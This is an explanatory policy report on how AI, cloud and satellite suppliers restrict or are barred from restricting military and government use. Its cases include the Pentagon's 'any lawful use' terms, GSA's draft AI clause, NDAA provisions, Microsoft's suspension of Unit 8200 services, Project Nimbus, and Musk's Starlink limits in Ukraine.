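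Having several suppliers answers the worry about private control of war very well. If one company withdraws its model or a model starts to fail, staff can move to another, so no executive can decide a military question by threatening to leave. In principle, having several suppliers should also make use restrictions tolerable. The Pentagon could have left Anthropic's two bans in place and sent the forbidden tasks to a different model. Instead, under Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule, the Pentagon can choose among models, but they all come on the same terms.

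The reply does much less for the people safeguards are meant to protect. When an agency can choose among four models, the most permissive one determines what it can do. Strict safeguards on the other three protect those companies' reputations but not the public, unless the strict models are so much better that the agency uses them despite their refusals.

### The draft clause for civilian agencies

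The same demand soon reached civilian government. On 6 March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts for federal agencies, published a draft clause called "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems". The draft came a week after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* explains it in the context of that dispute.

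The first draft gave the government a licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It forbade refusals based on the supplier's own policies, gave the government ownership of its data and any custom developments, and barred suppliers from training on government data. *AI for Government* (2026), a note to contractors from the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the clause would have overridden all other contract terms on AI, including commercial licence terms. A developer's usage policy would therefore not have bound a federal agency that bought the developer's model through the catalogue.

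Industry objected quickly to the draft. According to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), it did not mention vendors' standard commercial terms, which GSA's catalogue contracts normally include. *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Holland & Knight, called the obligations "substantial and wide-ranging". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* (2026) warned that the draft could limit competition and raise the government's costs. On 19 March GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and dropped the clause from its next catalogue update.

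GSA published a second draft on 17 June with a narrower title about safeguarding data within large language models. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new draft retreated from the broad licence for any lawful purpose. It also exempted trade secrets from the documents that contractors must hand over, protected data they already owned, and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix a breach before terminating a contract for cause.

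Contractors used a public comment process to get a change that Anthropic could not get in private talks with the Pentagon. They probably succeeded because the first draft would have burdened many ordinary contractors who had no quarrel with the government and whose complaints were about cost. Civilian agencies also have less need than a military command to be certain that a model will respond in an emergency.

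GSA announced a public listening session for 14 July, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird reports that officials asked for specific suggestions at the session. The clause was still a proposal then and not binding.

### What Congress has done

Congress has not legislated on whether a company may restrict how the Pentagon uses its AI model. The annual defence policy bill was the obvious place for such a rule, but neither the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its fiscal 2027 version nor the House subcommittee's summary of its AI provisions lists one. Both chambers concentrated on what the Pentagon itself must do.

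The Senate committee's text goes further. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that it would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and explain what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The text would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It is less specific on domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology. A Pentagon testing office would check that weapons work as expected, though the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

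Such a law would strengthen Google's contract without amending it. "Any lawful government purpose" covers whatever the law permits, so if Congress forbade a use, every supplier's agreement would immediately stop allowing it. This is a better remedy than a supplier's own ban, because a rival could not get around it by offering looser terms. The Senate text would achieve this for weapons but much less for surveillance.

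The House text defers more to the Pentagon. It would require officials to update their policy on autonomous weapons and adopts the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, also contains a modest protection for suppliers. It would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents, including cases in which a system operates outside its approved "safety, legal, or mission guardrails". Contractors and subcontractors at any level could report incidents in good faith without the Pentagon punishing them for the report alone. A developer whose model runs inside another company's product could report an incident too, if it found out about it.

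Both bills would also shift data rights in the state's favour. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, writes that they make government-purpose rights the default. The Senate version applies this only to noncommercial purchases. The House version covers all technical data and software under a contract unless someone proves otherwise, so a developer such as Google might have to show that it built its model with its own money. The new default would not, however, oblige the developer to deliver the weights.

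None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill on 22 July, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own bill. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that committee staff were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 December, reported that lawmakers were still arguing over what to include, particularly on chip exports. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will start again.

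### A review body inside the company

A company could also set its own limits before it signs a contract. A former Google DeepMind researcher has published a detailed plan for doing so, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, written with Google's internal politics in mind.

Under the plan, the company's AI may not help to select and attack targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each engagement. A system that produces recommendations too quickly for anyone to assess them does not meet this standard, even if someone formally approves each one. Automated defence against incoming weapons is exempt, which would probably cover the drone attack that Emil Michael described to Anthropic. The AI also may not turn bulk data, including data that an agency bought from a broker, into profiles of people who are not already specific subjects of investigation.

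A seven-member body would check contracts against these standards. Four members would come from AI research, two from the unit that sells to governments and one from outside with independent expertise. Contracts for logistics or translation would go ahead at once, and the body would review sensitive ones before they were signed, normally within ten business days. It could not block a deal, but a yearly report to all AI employees would record how often the chief executive had rejected its findings. Management could not change or dissolve the body without giving 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings.

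Under the plan, the company would also respond to "all lawful use" by asking to see the legal memoranda that justify the intended uses and declining the uses that failed its standards. Sensitive work would have to run in the cloud, where the company could monitor it and suspend the service. For disconnected networks, the company would supply only models from which engineers had removed general targeting and profiling abilities.

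Under its January strategy, the Pentagon would almost certainly reject most of this, so the body would tell the chief executive to refuse the contract, and the chief executive would decide whether to overrule it. That might still be useful, because staff would learn of any override from a yearly report instead of reading about a signed deal in the press a day after sending a letter. But the report would give only counts, and the employees who read it would have no more power than those who signed the letter.

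The plan relies on fear of lawsuits to persuade management. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a contractor that had supplied interrogators to the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, although it had worked under government direction. No court has held an AI supplier liable on a comparable theory. The plan would keep the body's deliberations under attorney-client privilege, so that opponents could not obtain them, while letting the company release them selectively to prove its diligence. Courts often refuse to let a party disclose the privileged material that helps it and withhold the rest, and the public would have little reason to trust a safety record that the company could hide when it was embarrassing.

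## Microsoft and Israel's military, and a contract that forbids cutting off service

Google accepted stricter terms from Israel in 2021 than it did from the Pentagon five years later, when it gave up its veto over the use of Gemini. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a cloud contract that reportedly forbids them to suspend service even if the customer breaks their rules. Microsoft lost that tender but sold cloud services to Israel's Defence Ministry under separate contracts, on its standard terms. In September 2025 it switched off some of those services, one of the few times a technology company has publicly enforced its terms against a military customer.

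### A first review that found no breach

In early 2025 AP reported on the Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and some Microsoft employees protested. In May the company acknowledged selling advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war in Gaza (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025). Microsoft (2025) called this a standard commercial relationship and said Israel's defence ministry had to follow the same acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct as any other customer. It said it had gone beyond those contracts only in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when it gave limited emergency help with rescuing hostages, though it turned down some of Israel's requests.

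Microsoft and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

Microsoft admitted in the same statement that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. Microsoft does run the Azure servers, but it promises not to read customers' content there in an investigation of this kind. A review with both limits could find a breach only if an employee mentioned it or a document recorded it.

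### Recordings on servers in the Netherlands

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that since 2022 Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, had used Azure to store recordings of millions of mobile phone calls that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank made each day. According to Arab News' summary, *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud*, the work followed a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The journalists also reported, citing their sources, that the military had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes, to blackmail and detain people, and to justify killings afterwards. Microsoft has not confirmed that the recordings were used in these ways.

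Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so if the report was true, the ministry had broken them. On 15 August the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with technical help from a consulting firm.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president told staff that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting and had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. According to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), investigators looked only at Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never opened the ministry's content. The evidence included the amount of Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

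A supplier's storage records can support or weaken a suspicion from another source about what a customer is storing, but they cannot identify the data. The Guardian's sources spoke of "a million calls an hour". If each call lasted three minutes and the unit stored it at a low sound quality of 16 kilobits per second, one recording would take up about 0.36 megabytes. A million calls an hour, around the clock, would add almost nine terabytes a day, or about three petabytes a year. The supplier could see that volume in its billing records, but an archive of satellite images might be just as large.

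Some news outlets reported a firmer finding than Microsoft made. In the newspaper Israel Hayom, Bet Levi (2025) wrote in *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* that the company had determined that the unit stored and analysed millions of Palestinian calls on Azure. Microsoft has never published such a finding, and it could hardly have made one without opening the files. It acted on a specific outside allegation that matched its own records, and gave the ministry a chance to show that the disabled services complied with the terms. It has not published the ministry's answer.

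This seems a reasonable way to enforce a contract when the supplier isn't allowed to read the customer's data. It requires an explanation from the customer, the only party that can easily give one. But it can't start without an allegation. Microsoft presumably had most of the same storage bills in May, when its first review found nothing. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

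Pressure from staff probably mattered too, though how much is unclear. According to an AP story in The New Arab, about a dozen employees had been fired or arrested after protests over the company's work for Israel. Smith began his message by acknowledging how many employees cared about the subject.

### What Microsoft left running

Only one part of the ministry lost services. Microsoft continued to protect Israel against cyberattacks, and its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, still listed software, professional services, Azure and AI translation among what the company provides to the ministry. Translation is sensitive because an intelligence agency that intercepts Arabic phone calls has an obvious use for it. Microsoft has not explained how it distinguishes acceptable translation from the kind it disabled.

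The final report, published in early June 2026, set out new checks on Microsoft's contracts with security agencies worldwide, according to Adelson (2026) on the Israeli news site ynet. Microsoft will review these contracts more strictly before signing them, and re-examine existing ones when circumstances change, for instance when a war breaks out. It is giving employees more guidance, and they can now report concerns anonymously through a channel called Trusted Technology Review. It will also review how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.

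The last of these may matter most for detecting a breach, because employees with a clearance may know what a military customer is doing but be legally unable to tell head office. In May the Israeli business daily Globes reported that the head of Microsoft Israel was leaving after an internal review of his office's work with the defence establishment, and that several managers had also left. According to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*, headquarters had temporarily put the French office in charge. Microsoft declined to comment on the reported investigation. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) adds that headquarters wanted to know whether the Israeli office had been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The final report mentions neither the departures nor that question.

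None of the new steps lets Microsoft see more of its customers' stored data. The new reporting channel could bring information to headquarters more directly, since an employee who might have gone to a newspaper in 2025 can now report internally. It would not have helped if the only people who knew were Israeli soldiers, or employees bound by secrecy.

### Where the data went

Intelligence sources told The Guardian in 2025 that Unit 8200 planned to move its archive of calls to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's final report, relying on press coverage, states that the ministry "apparently planned" to transfer the data to a competitor. In May 2026 Globes reported that some Israeli defence systems had moved to Amazon and Google in recent months, and that the ministry would probably renew its main Microsoft contracts later that year on a smaller scale.

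Nobody has publicly confirmed that Amazon now holds the recordings. It is plausible, because the unit had ample time to copy the data in the seven weeks between the newspaper report and the cut-off, and Amazon already had a contract to host military data. If the recordings did move there, Microsoft's decision ended only its own part in the surveillance, though it perhaps caused the unit some expense and delay. The decision would also have pushed the archive from a supplier that could cut off service to one that had reportedly promised not to.

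### What Israel bought in Project Nimbus

In 2021, Israel awarded Amazon and Google the $1.2 billion Nimbus contract to move the data of its ministries, public authorities and armed forces onto commercial clouds. Globes' *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender* put the cost of the cloud sites the companies would build in Israel at 4 billion shekels. Google estimated in an internal report that its Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, with banks and drug companies among the customers.

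The full contract is not public, so claims about its terms are only as reliable as their sources. In 2021 Data Center Dynamics reported that Zviel Ganz, a Finance Ministry lawyer, was asked by reporters whether the companies could shut down services and said the tender requirements did not allow it. The government also published a 63-page overview of the contract on its procurement portal. According to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024), the overview provides that a set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" are "the only terms that shall apply", and that the government may use any service in the suppliers' catalogue. The adjusted terms are confidential.

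In December 2020 a Google lawyer warned executives that its contract with Israel would be "non negotiable", that Israel could change it unilaterally, and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted uses. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes a risk assessment from January 2021, three months before the award, in which Google expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use its software. The customers could use the services for anything legal under the laws that applied to them. According to a later internal report, Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away".

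Google went ahead even though its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants had all warned that the services might contribute to human rights violations, including in the West Bank, according to a New York Times story republished by Deccan Herald. One consultancy advised the company to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. The Intercept reported that by 2022 Google had made its full range of cloud AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the Defence Ministry.

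The most detailed claims come from Finance Ministry documents leaked to The Guardian, including a finalised version of the contract. The Wire, an Indian news site, republished +972's October 2025 article based on them. According to the article, the companies may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service or their policies later change. A company that did so would face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract. Dawn, quoting The Guardian, reports that the contract treats such a restriction as discrimination against the Israeli government. Officials had foreseen pressure from employees, shareholders and foreign courts, and wanted to prevent a supplier from deciding that "a certain customer is causing them damage". The journalists also report that the companies' readiness to accept these terms helped them win the contract over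 Microsoft.

A second, stranger clause applies if a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company would then have to send the Israeli government a payment based on the foreign country's dialling code. For an order in Italy, whose code is 39, it would pay 3,900 shekels. If identifying the country would reveal too much, it would pay 100,000 shekels instead. Former American prosecutors told The Guardian that such a signal could break a gag order, and Israeli officials had noted that their demands might conflict with US law. No one has shown that either company ever made such a payment.

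### How the companies answer

Google says the idea that it would evade its legal duties is "categorically wrong". Amazon says it has no processes for getting around confidentiality obligations, and Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless.

The answers about the ban on cutting off service are much less direct. Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted and repeated, as it has for years, that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. Amazon would not discuss its customer. The Finance Ministry came close to confirming the ban when it said that both companies were "bound by stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests".

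Google's statement may be true but misleading. The government agreed to follow the acceptable use policy, but an internal report suggests that Google saw the policy mainly as a ban on things like sexual images and computer viruses, which a state was unlikely to post. According to the report, any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be settled in the way most favourable to the government. The policy may therefore apply to the contract without giving Google any way to enforce it.

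Google has also said that Nimbus is "not directed at" sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. According to its internal papers, unclassified work for the Defence Ministry and the domestic security agency, Shin Bet, falls under Nimbus, and classified work falls under a second contract. The papers also describe a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the state that they could not share with Google. Microsoft is now reviewing the same difficulty, which was part of Google's deal from the start. OpenAI could face it too, because it relies on cleared staff as well as its own filters to monitor the Pentagon's use of its models.

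### Photographs on Amazon's cloud

A Guardian investigation in November 2026 reported that in early 2024 an Israeli military department uploaded about 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. According to The Times of Israel's *IDF uploaded millions of photos of Palestinians*, the military reportedly used the software early in the war to find and identify hostages and suspected members of armed groups. It is not known whether the photographs include any that soldiers took at checkpoints in Gaza.

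Amazon again said that it has no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud, according to a spokesperson quoted in Arab News' *Millions of Palestinians' photos uploaded by Israel to Amazon facial recognition platform*. But the department had reportedly told Amazon in early 2024 that it wanted Rekognition for a facial recognition project, and soldiers had visited Amazon's Tel Aviv offices to explore such uses. Amazon called those visits routine, but it could have asked what the project was for without looking at any photographs.

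It is less clear that Amazon had grounds to act. Biometric Update's *Amazon's facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance* notes that Amazon's current rules against unlawful tracking date from January 2025, a year after the photographs were uploaded, and that its limits on facial recognition cover the police but not military intelligence. An older policy already forbade illegal activity and let Amazon disable offending resources. The reporting does not establish that anyone broke these rules or that the Nimbus contract stopped Amazon from enforcing them. The photographs were also uploaded well before Microsoft's cut-off, so they are not evidence that Unit 8200 moved its recordings to Amazon afterwards.

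EFF, an American digital rights group, wrote to both companies to ask how they were keeping their human rights promises. Neither gave a substantive reply.

### The price of switching off anyway

A government that moves its whole administration onto foreign companies' computers has good reason to want guaranteed service. Bet Levi's article raises the question of how far Israel's army depends on American firms. By 2022, Ukraine's reliance on Starlink, a satellite network that one man controls, had shown how vulnerable such a customer can be. Israel's officials thought about this risk earlier than most. In his June memorandum on AI, Trump seeks a similar guarantee for American agencies.

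A contract can guarantee continued service without going as far as Nimbus reportedly does. Under the standard American disputes clause, a contractor that has to keep working can still contest a breach and win. The reported Nimbus terms also keep the service running, but they remove most of the supplier's grounds for complaint, since they permit almost any use that is lawful in Israel. A buyer that feared only a sudden interruption could have settled for a clause like the American one, perhaps with a long notice period before any suspension.

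Amazon could still technically disable an account despite the Nimbus terms, but it would face expensive penalties, and Israeli courts would hear the dispute because the contract is under Israel's exclusive jurisdiction. A company might cut off service anyway if a foreign court or sanctions law compelled it to, or if the scandal of continuing cost it more than the penalties. Neither the size of the penalties nor any list of exceptions is public, so outsiders cannot tell how much pressure it would take to make a company do so.

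Competition makes a supplier less likely to keep the power to cut off service. Microsoft lost the tender, then lost some of its remaining defence work after it enforced its terms. Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools* summarises documents in which a Google employee pushed to give the Defence Ministry more access to the company's AI and warned that the ministry might otherwise turn to Amazon. Google and Amazon hold the same contract, so a refusal by one would have little effect unless the other refused too.

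A company that signed away its right to intervene could still be held legally responsible. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that a civil case might depend on whether Google "knew or should have known" of the risk that its software would serve serious abuses. Google's own risk assessment would be evidence against it. Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights said that a company has to react as the risk of misuse grows, which a ban on suspending service makes difficult. But there is almost no precedent for holding a software supplier complicit in an army's crimes, and it is unclear whether foreign victims could sue an American company in US courts.

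## Starlink in Ukraine, a military service under one owner's control

Israel reportedly made Amazon and Google promise never to cut off its service. Ukraine had no such promise in February 2022, when its army began to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Starlink is a communications network rather than AI, but it is the best-documented case of an army depending on a service whose private owner decides where it works. The customer holds the terminals, but the company runs the network and can change or stop it remotely, much as it could with a hosted AI model. SpaceX also sells AI to the Pentagon, because it took over xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026.

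### How Ukraine came to depend on it

Early in the invasion, a cyberattack that Western officials attribute to Russia disrupted another satellite operator. On 26 February 2022, Ukrainian deputy prime minister Mykhailo Fedorov asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals. Musk replied ten hours later that the service was active. SpaceX and the US government had discussed supplying Ukraine before the war began, according to a Reuters investigation that Insurance Journal (2025) republished.

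Soldiers used the terminals to reach their commanders, send video from drones and aim long-range artillery. Civilians depended on them too. In Irpin, a besieged town near Kyiv, wounded soldiers had been firing flares to call for medical help. Fortune (2022) reported that terminals arrived in mid-March and let health workers take calls from patients again.

SpaceX donated the first terminals, and Poland, the United States and Germany supplied others. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000. Poland says it bought about half of them and pays the subscriptions, at a total cost of about $89 million. In October 2022 Musk complained that SpaceX was on course to spend $100 million on Ukraine by the end of the year and could not fund the service indefinitely. He reversed himself the next day.

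### A refusal near Crimea and a cut at Kherson

In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea in September 2022 to stop a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Isaacson soon withdrew that account. The Washington Post, which had printed an extract, said in a correction quoted by The Daily Wire that coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast was already off, and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. Musk gave much the same account, saying that agreeing to the request would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023).

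The refusal is therefore undisputed, and the story that Musk cut off service during an attack is wrong. But according to Isaacson, the Ukrainians had believed coverage reached Crimea, and discovering a limit during an operation does an army nearly as much damage as an interruption in service.

The second episode was an actual interruption of service, if Reuters is right. Three people familiar with the order said that Musk told a senior engineer around 30 September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to hit targets. A Ukrainian military official said that troops failed to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav as a result. A signals specialist remembered the outage lasting several hours, while a drone expert remembered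 it lasting several days. Ukraine later took Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

A SpaceX spokesperson called the report "inaccurate" without naming an error. Four months before it appeared, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing." The evidence for an outage is strong, because people on the front line described it independently of SpaceX's staff. The evidence that Musk ordered it depends on three unnamed people, though their accounts agree and SpaceX has offered no other explanation. His reasons are less clear. The three believed he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear strike, and some senior American officials had the same fear. When Ukrainians called the Pentagon during the outage, officials could explain very little.

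### What the Pentagon's contract changed

In mid-2023 the Pentagon signed an agreement to pay for Starlink in Ukraine. It has not disclosed the terms, but the research firm Quilty Space puts the value at $537 million. The agreement resolved Musk's complaint about cost, though it is unclear whether SpaceX still pays for any equipment or connections.

Many in Washington wanted the government to decide on coverage as well. In September 2023 Jack Reed, then chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that no private citizen "can have the last word when it comes to U.S. national security" (Fortune, 2023). Part of the answer was Starshield, a version of the service that SpaceX developed for governments and armed forces. Ukraine gets Starshield through an agreement with the US government and uses it to fly reconnaissance drones and intercept Russian ones, according to *Zelensky says Musk-owned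 satellite system throttled again* (Ravid, 2026).

Musk still seems to decide whether Ukraine can use Starlink inside Russia. He has allowed Ukraine to use it within its own borders, including the occupied regions, but not on Russian territory. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Donald Trump to help him get Musk's permission, but Trump did not commit himself, according to *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026).

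Zelensky gave a different account in August, saying he had persuaded Trump and agreed on funding with European leaders, only to learn that Musk had never approved the idea. He said Trump felt tricked. The Financial Times reported that Musk was open to the strikes and considered them the White House's decision, but *Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia*, in the Kyiv Independent, cites three sources who said he still opposed them as an escalation. In all of these accounts, a head of state was asking the American president to help persuade a contractor, which he would hardly have needed to do if the 2023 contract had clearly given the Pentagon the decision.

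### The speed limits of 2026

Russian forces had also obtained terminals. According to a summary of Financial Times reporting by the Romanian agency Mediafax, Ukraine and SpaceX have worked together since February 2026 to stop Russia from guiding drones through Starlink. Fedorov, by then defence minister, started the talks with Musk on this. He warned that Russia could use Starlink to control drones from Moscow and steer them beyond the reach of Ukrainian radar.

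A speed limit of 70 to 90 km/h on commercial terminals over Ukraine dates from the same month and was probably one of these measures. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, described it in a social media post reported by the Ukrainian site Censor.NET in *Ukraine is physically unable to use commercial Starlink for strikes*. Infantry terminals seldom move that fast, but terminals on attack drones do. The limit also stops Ukraine's own fast drones, so they needed Starshield, which had no speed limit. Part of Ukraine's air defence therefore depended on a setting that someone could change from the United States.

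On the night of 13 October 2026, someone changed the service, and Starshield terminals on fast-moving drones lost their connection. Service soon returned at speeds up to about 160 km/h, though some units reported failures from 130 km/h. At those speeds, interceptors could not catch the faster Russian drones. The limits lasted until 24 October, and Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks in that time, according to a letter to Musk from senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026).

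The trouble returned in November. A Ukrainian official told Ravid that 10 percent of missions were affected on the first day, 50 percent on the second, and that every mission was failing by the third. SpaceX called the information "false" and denied any change (Cook, 2026, *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield*). By late November Zelensky said service was back to normal in areas Kyiv controls, but a limit of about 161 km/h remained along the front and in the occupied territories (Fakti.bg, *Zelensky*). Ukraine can still intercept drones over its own territory, but he told the BBC that by then it is often too late.

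### Who ordered the slowdown

Musk said on 14 October that the US military, "and ultimately POTUS", decides any limits on Starshield. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that Pentagon leaders had received a message from inside the White House that the service needed to slow down (Military Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). A senior official replied that the president had made no such request.

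The Wall Street Journal's sources said Musk gave the order. According to the version in Hindustan Times' *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, some officials thought he had acted alone, while another person said he had first spoken to senior officials, including Trump. SpaceX representatives then called the White House to agree on a common message. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also attributes the decision to Musk.

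Hegseth denied giving any directive and said that SpaceX could make such decisions under its terms of service. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that Ukraine had no access to Starshield at all, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine's Military Starlink Network Slowdown*. Rubio's claim contradicts nearly every other account, including those of the senators and Musk.

On 24 October Musk admitted that SpaceX had restricted commercial Starlink because Ukraine had used it "for offensive drone strikes", but he attributed the Starshield limits to the government (Associated Press' *Ukraine Disputes Elon Musk's Claim That Its Military Violated Starlink's Terms* (2026)). Beskrestnov replied that the existing speed limit made it impossible to carry out such strikes through the commercial service.

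Both newspaper accounts could be partly right. An official might have passed on the administration's anger over Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries, and Musk, who shared it, might have acted without a formal order. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had phoned Musk to ask him to lift the limits. Trump would not confirm the call, but said that "he's put everything back the way it was". This comment is the best public evidence that SpaceX could act on its own, since a president who controlled the setting would not have needed to ask.

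Musk's claim that the government owns Starshield may confuse two things. The Pentagon and its spy agencies have bought dedicated satellites, but Ukraine gets a service that the government buys and that runs over SpaceX's commercial satellites. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, drew this distinction in a letter to Musk on 20 November, and wrote that running the service over the commercial network "in no way" authorises SpaceX to change it unilaterally (Himes, 2026). He may be right, but nobody outside has seen the contract. A contractor that reduced a service without authority would ordinarily be in breach, and the government could claim money or cancel, but neither remedy would have helped a Ukrainian crew whose interceptor had just lost its signal.

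If Hegseth is right, the Pentagon bought a military service under terms that let the supplier restrict it. In the same year he had designated Anthropic a security risk for insisting on two restrictions that the company had no technical means of enforcing. But Anthropic's bans limited American forces, while the October limits fell mainly on an ally's. The Pentagon also had other AI models to turn to, whereas it has no satellite network comparable to Starlink.

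### An owner's interests

Musk's decisions over Ukraine show several kinds of conflict of interest, and money explains only some of them.

An owner's other businesses and foreign markets can create conflicts of interest. Tesla, Musk's car company, has a major factory in China, and Taiwanese officials have worried about what that would mean for Starlink in a war with Beijing. In February 2026 two Democratic senators, Warren and Kim, wrote to the Pentagon about ProPublica's reports that SpaceX had taken money from Chinese investors. SpaceX's satellites are also at risk, so an owner who limits an army's use of his network could be protecting his property as well as trying to keep the peace. Russia told the United Nations in September 2022 that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" in space could become a legitimate target, and the intelligence services of two NATO countries suspect that Russia is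 developing a weapon against Starlink.

Musk's political views are harder to separate from his judgement. Days after the reported cut at Kherson, he proposed that the annexed regions vote on whether to remain part of Ukraine. In October 2026, four days before the slowdown, he wrote that "Zelensky has gone too far". Senator Shaheen's office (2024) published a letter asking the Pentagon's inspector general and the attorney general to investigate a Wall Street Journal report that Musk had spoken several times with Vladimir Putin since 2022. None of this proves that he acted out of sympathy for Russia, and he kept most of Ukraine connected throughout.

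Musk had another conflict of interest in 2025, when he ran Trump's cost-cutting initiative, DOGE, as a special government employee, a temporary status for outside advisers. By then SpaceX had received about $19.8 billion in federal contracts, at least $3.8 billion of it in fiscal year 2024, according to a letter to the company from Senator Richard Blumenthal (2025). Via Satellite (2025) reported that Musk pushed to abolish the US aid agency, USAID, while its inspector general was investigating possible misuse of 5,000 Starlink terminals that the agency had given Ukraine.

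Profit gave Musk a reason to complain about costs in 2022, but it has since given SpaceX a reason to keep the Pentagon satisfied. Satisfying the Pentagon may not help Ukraine, though, if the administration is angry with Kyiv.

### What US law covers

A criminal statute forbids federal officials to take part in decisions that would affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer. It also covers special government employees, who may serve up to 130 days in a year, so it applied to Musk in 2025. Blumenthal argued that Musk's two roles might violate federal law. In a later letter to another of Musk's companies, Blumenthal (2025) accused DOGE of weakening the agencies that oversee his companies. These allegations come from a political opponent and do not establish a crime.

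The statute exempts the president and vice-president, and it does not count the holdings of an official's adult children. The Washington Post found that 15 companies with investment from Trump's sons had received $3.2 billion in federal contracts, investments and loans, mostly since he returned to office (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Democratic lawmakers asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, since most of the awards came from the Pentagon (Senator Warren's office (2026)). The finding does not show that any official steered an award to these firms. Under the statute, an official who knew of the sons' stakes would not have to step aside because of them alone.

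Procurement rules cover companies' conflicts of interest, which they call organisational conflicts of interest. A firm that helps the government write a contract's requirements should not normally compete for that contract. A firm should not judge its own products on the government's behalf, or use rivals' confidential information that it saw while working for the government. Contracting officers must avoid or reduce such conflicts, though senior officials can waive the rules. Another rule generally bars contracts with companies that government employees own or control, but it is looser for special government employees.

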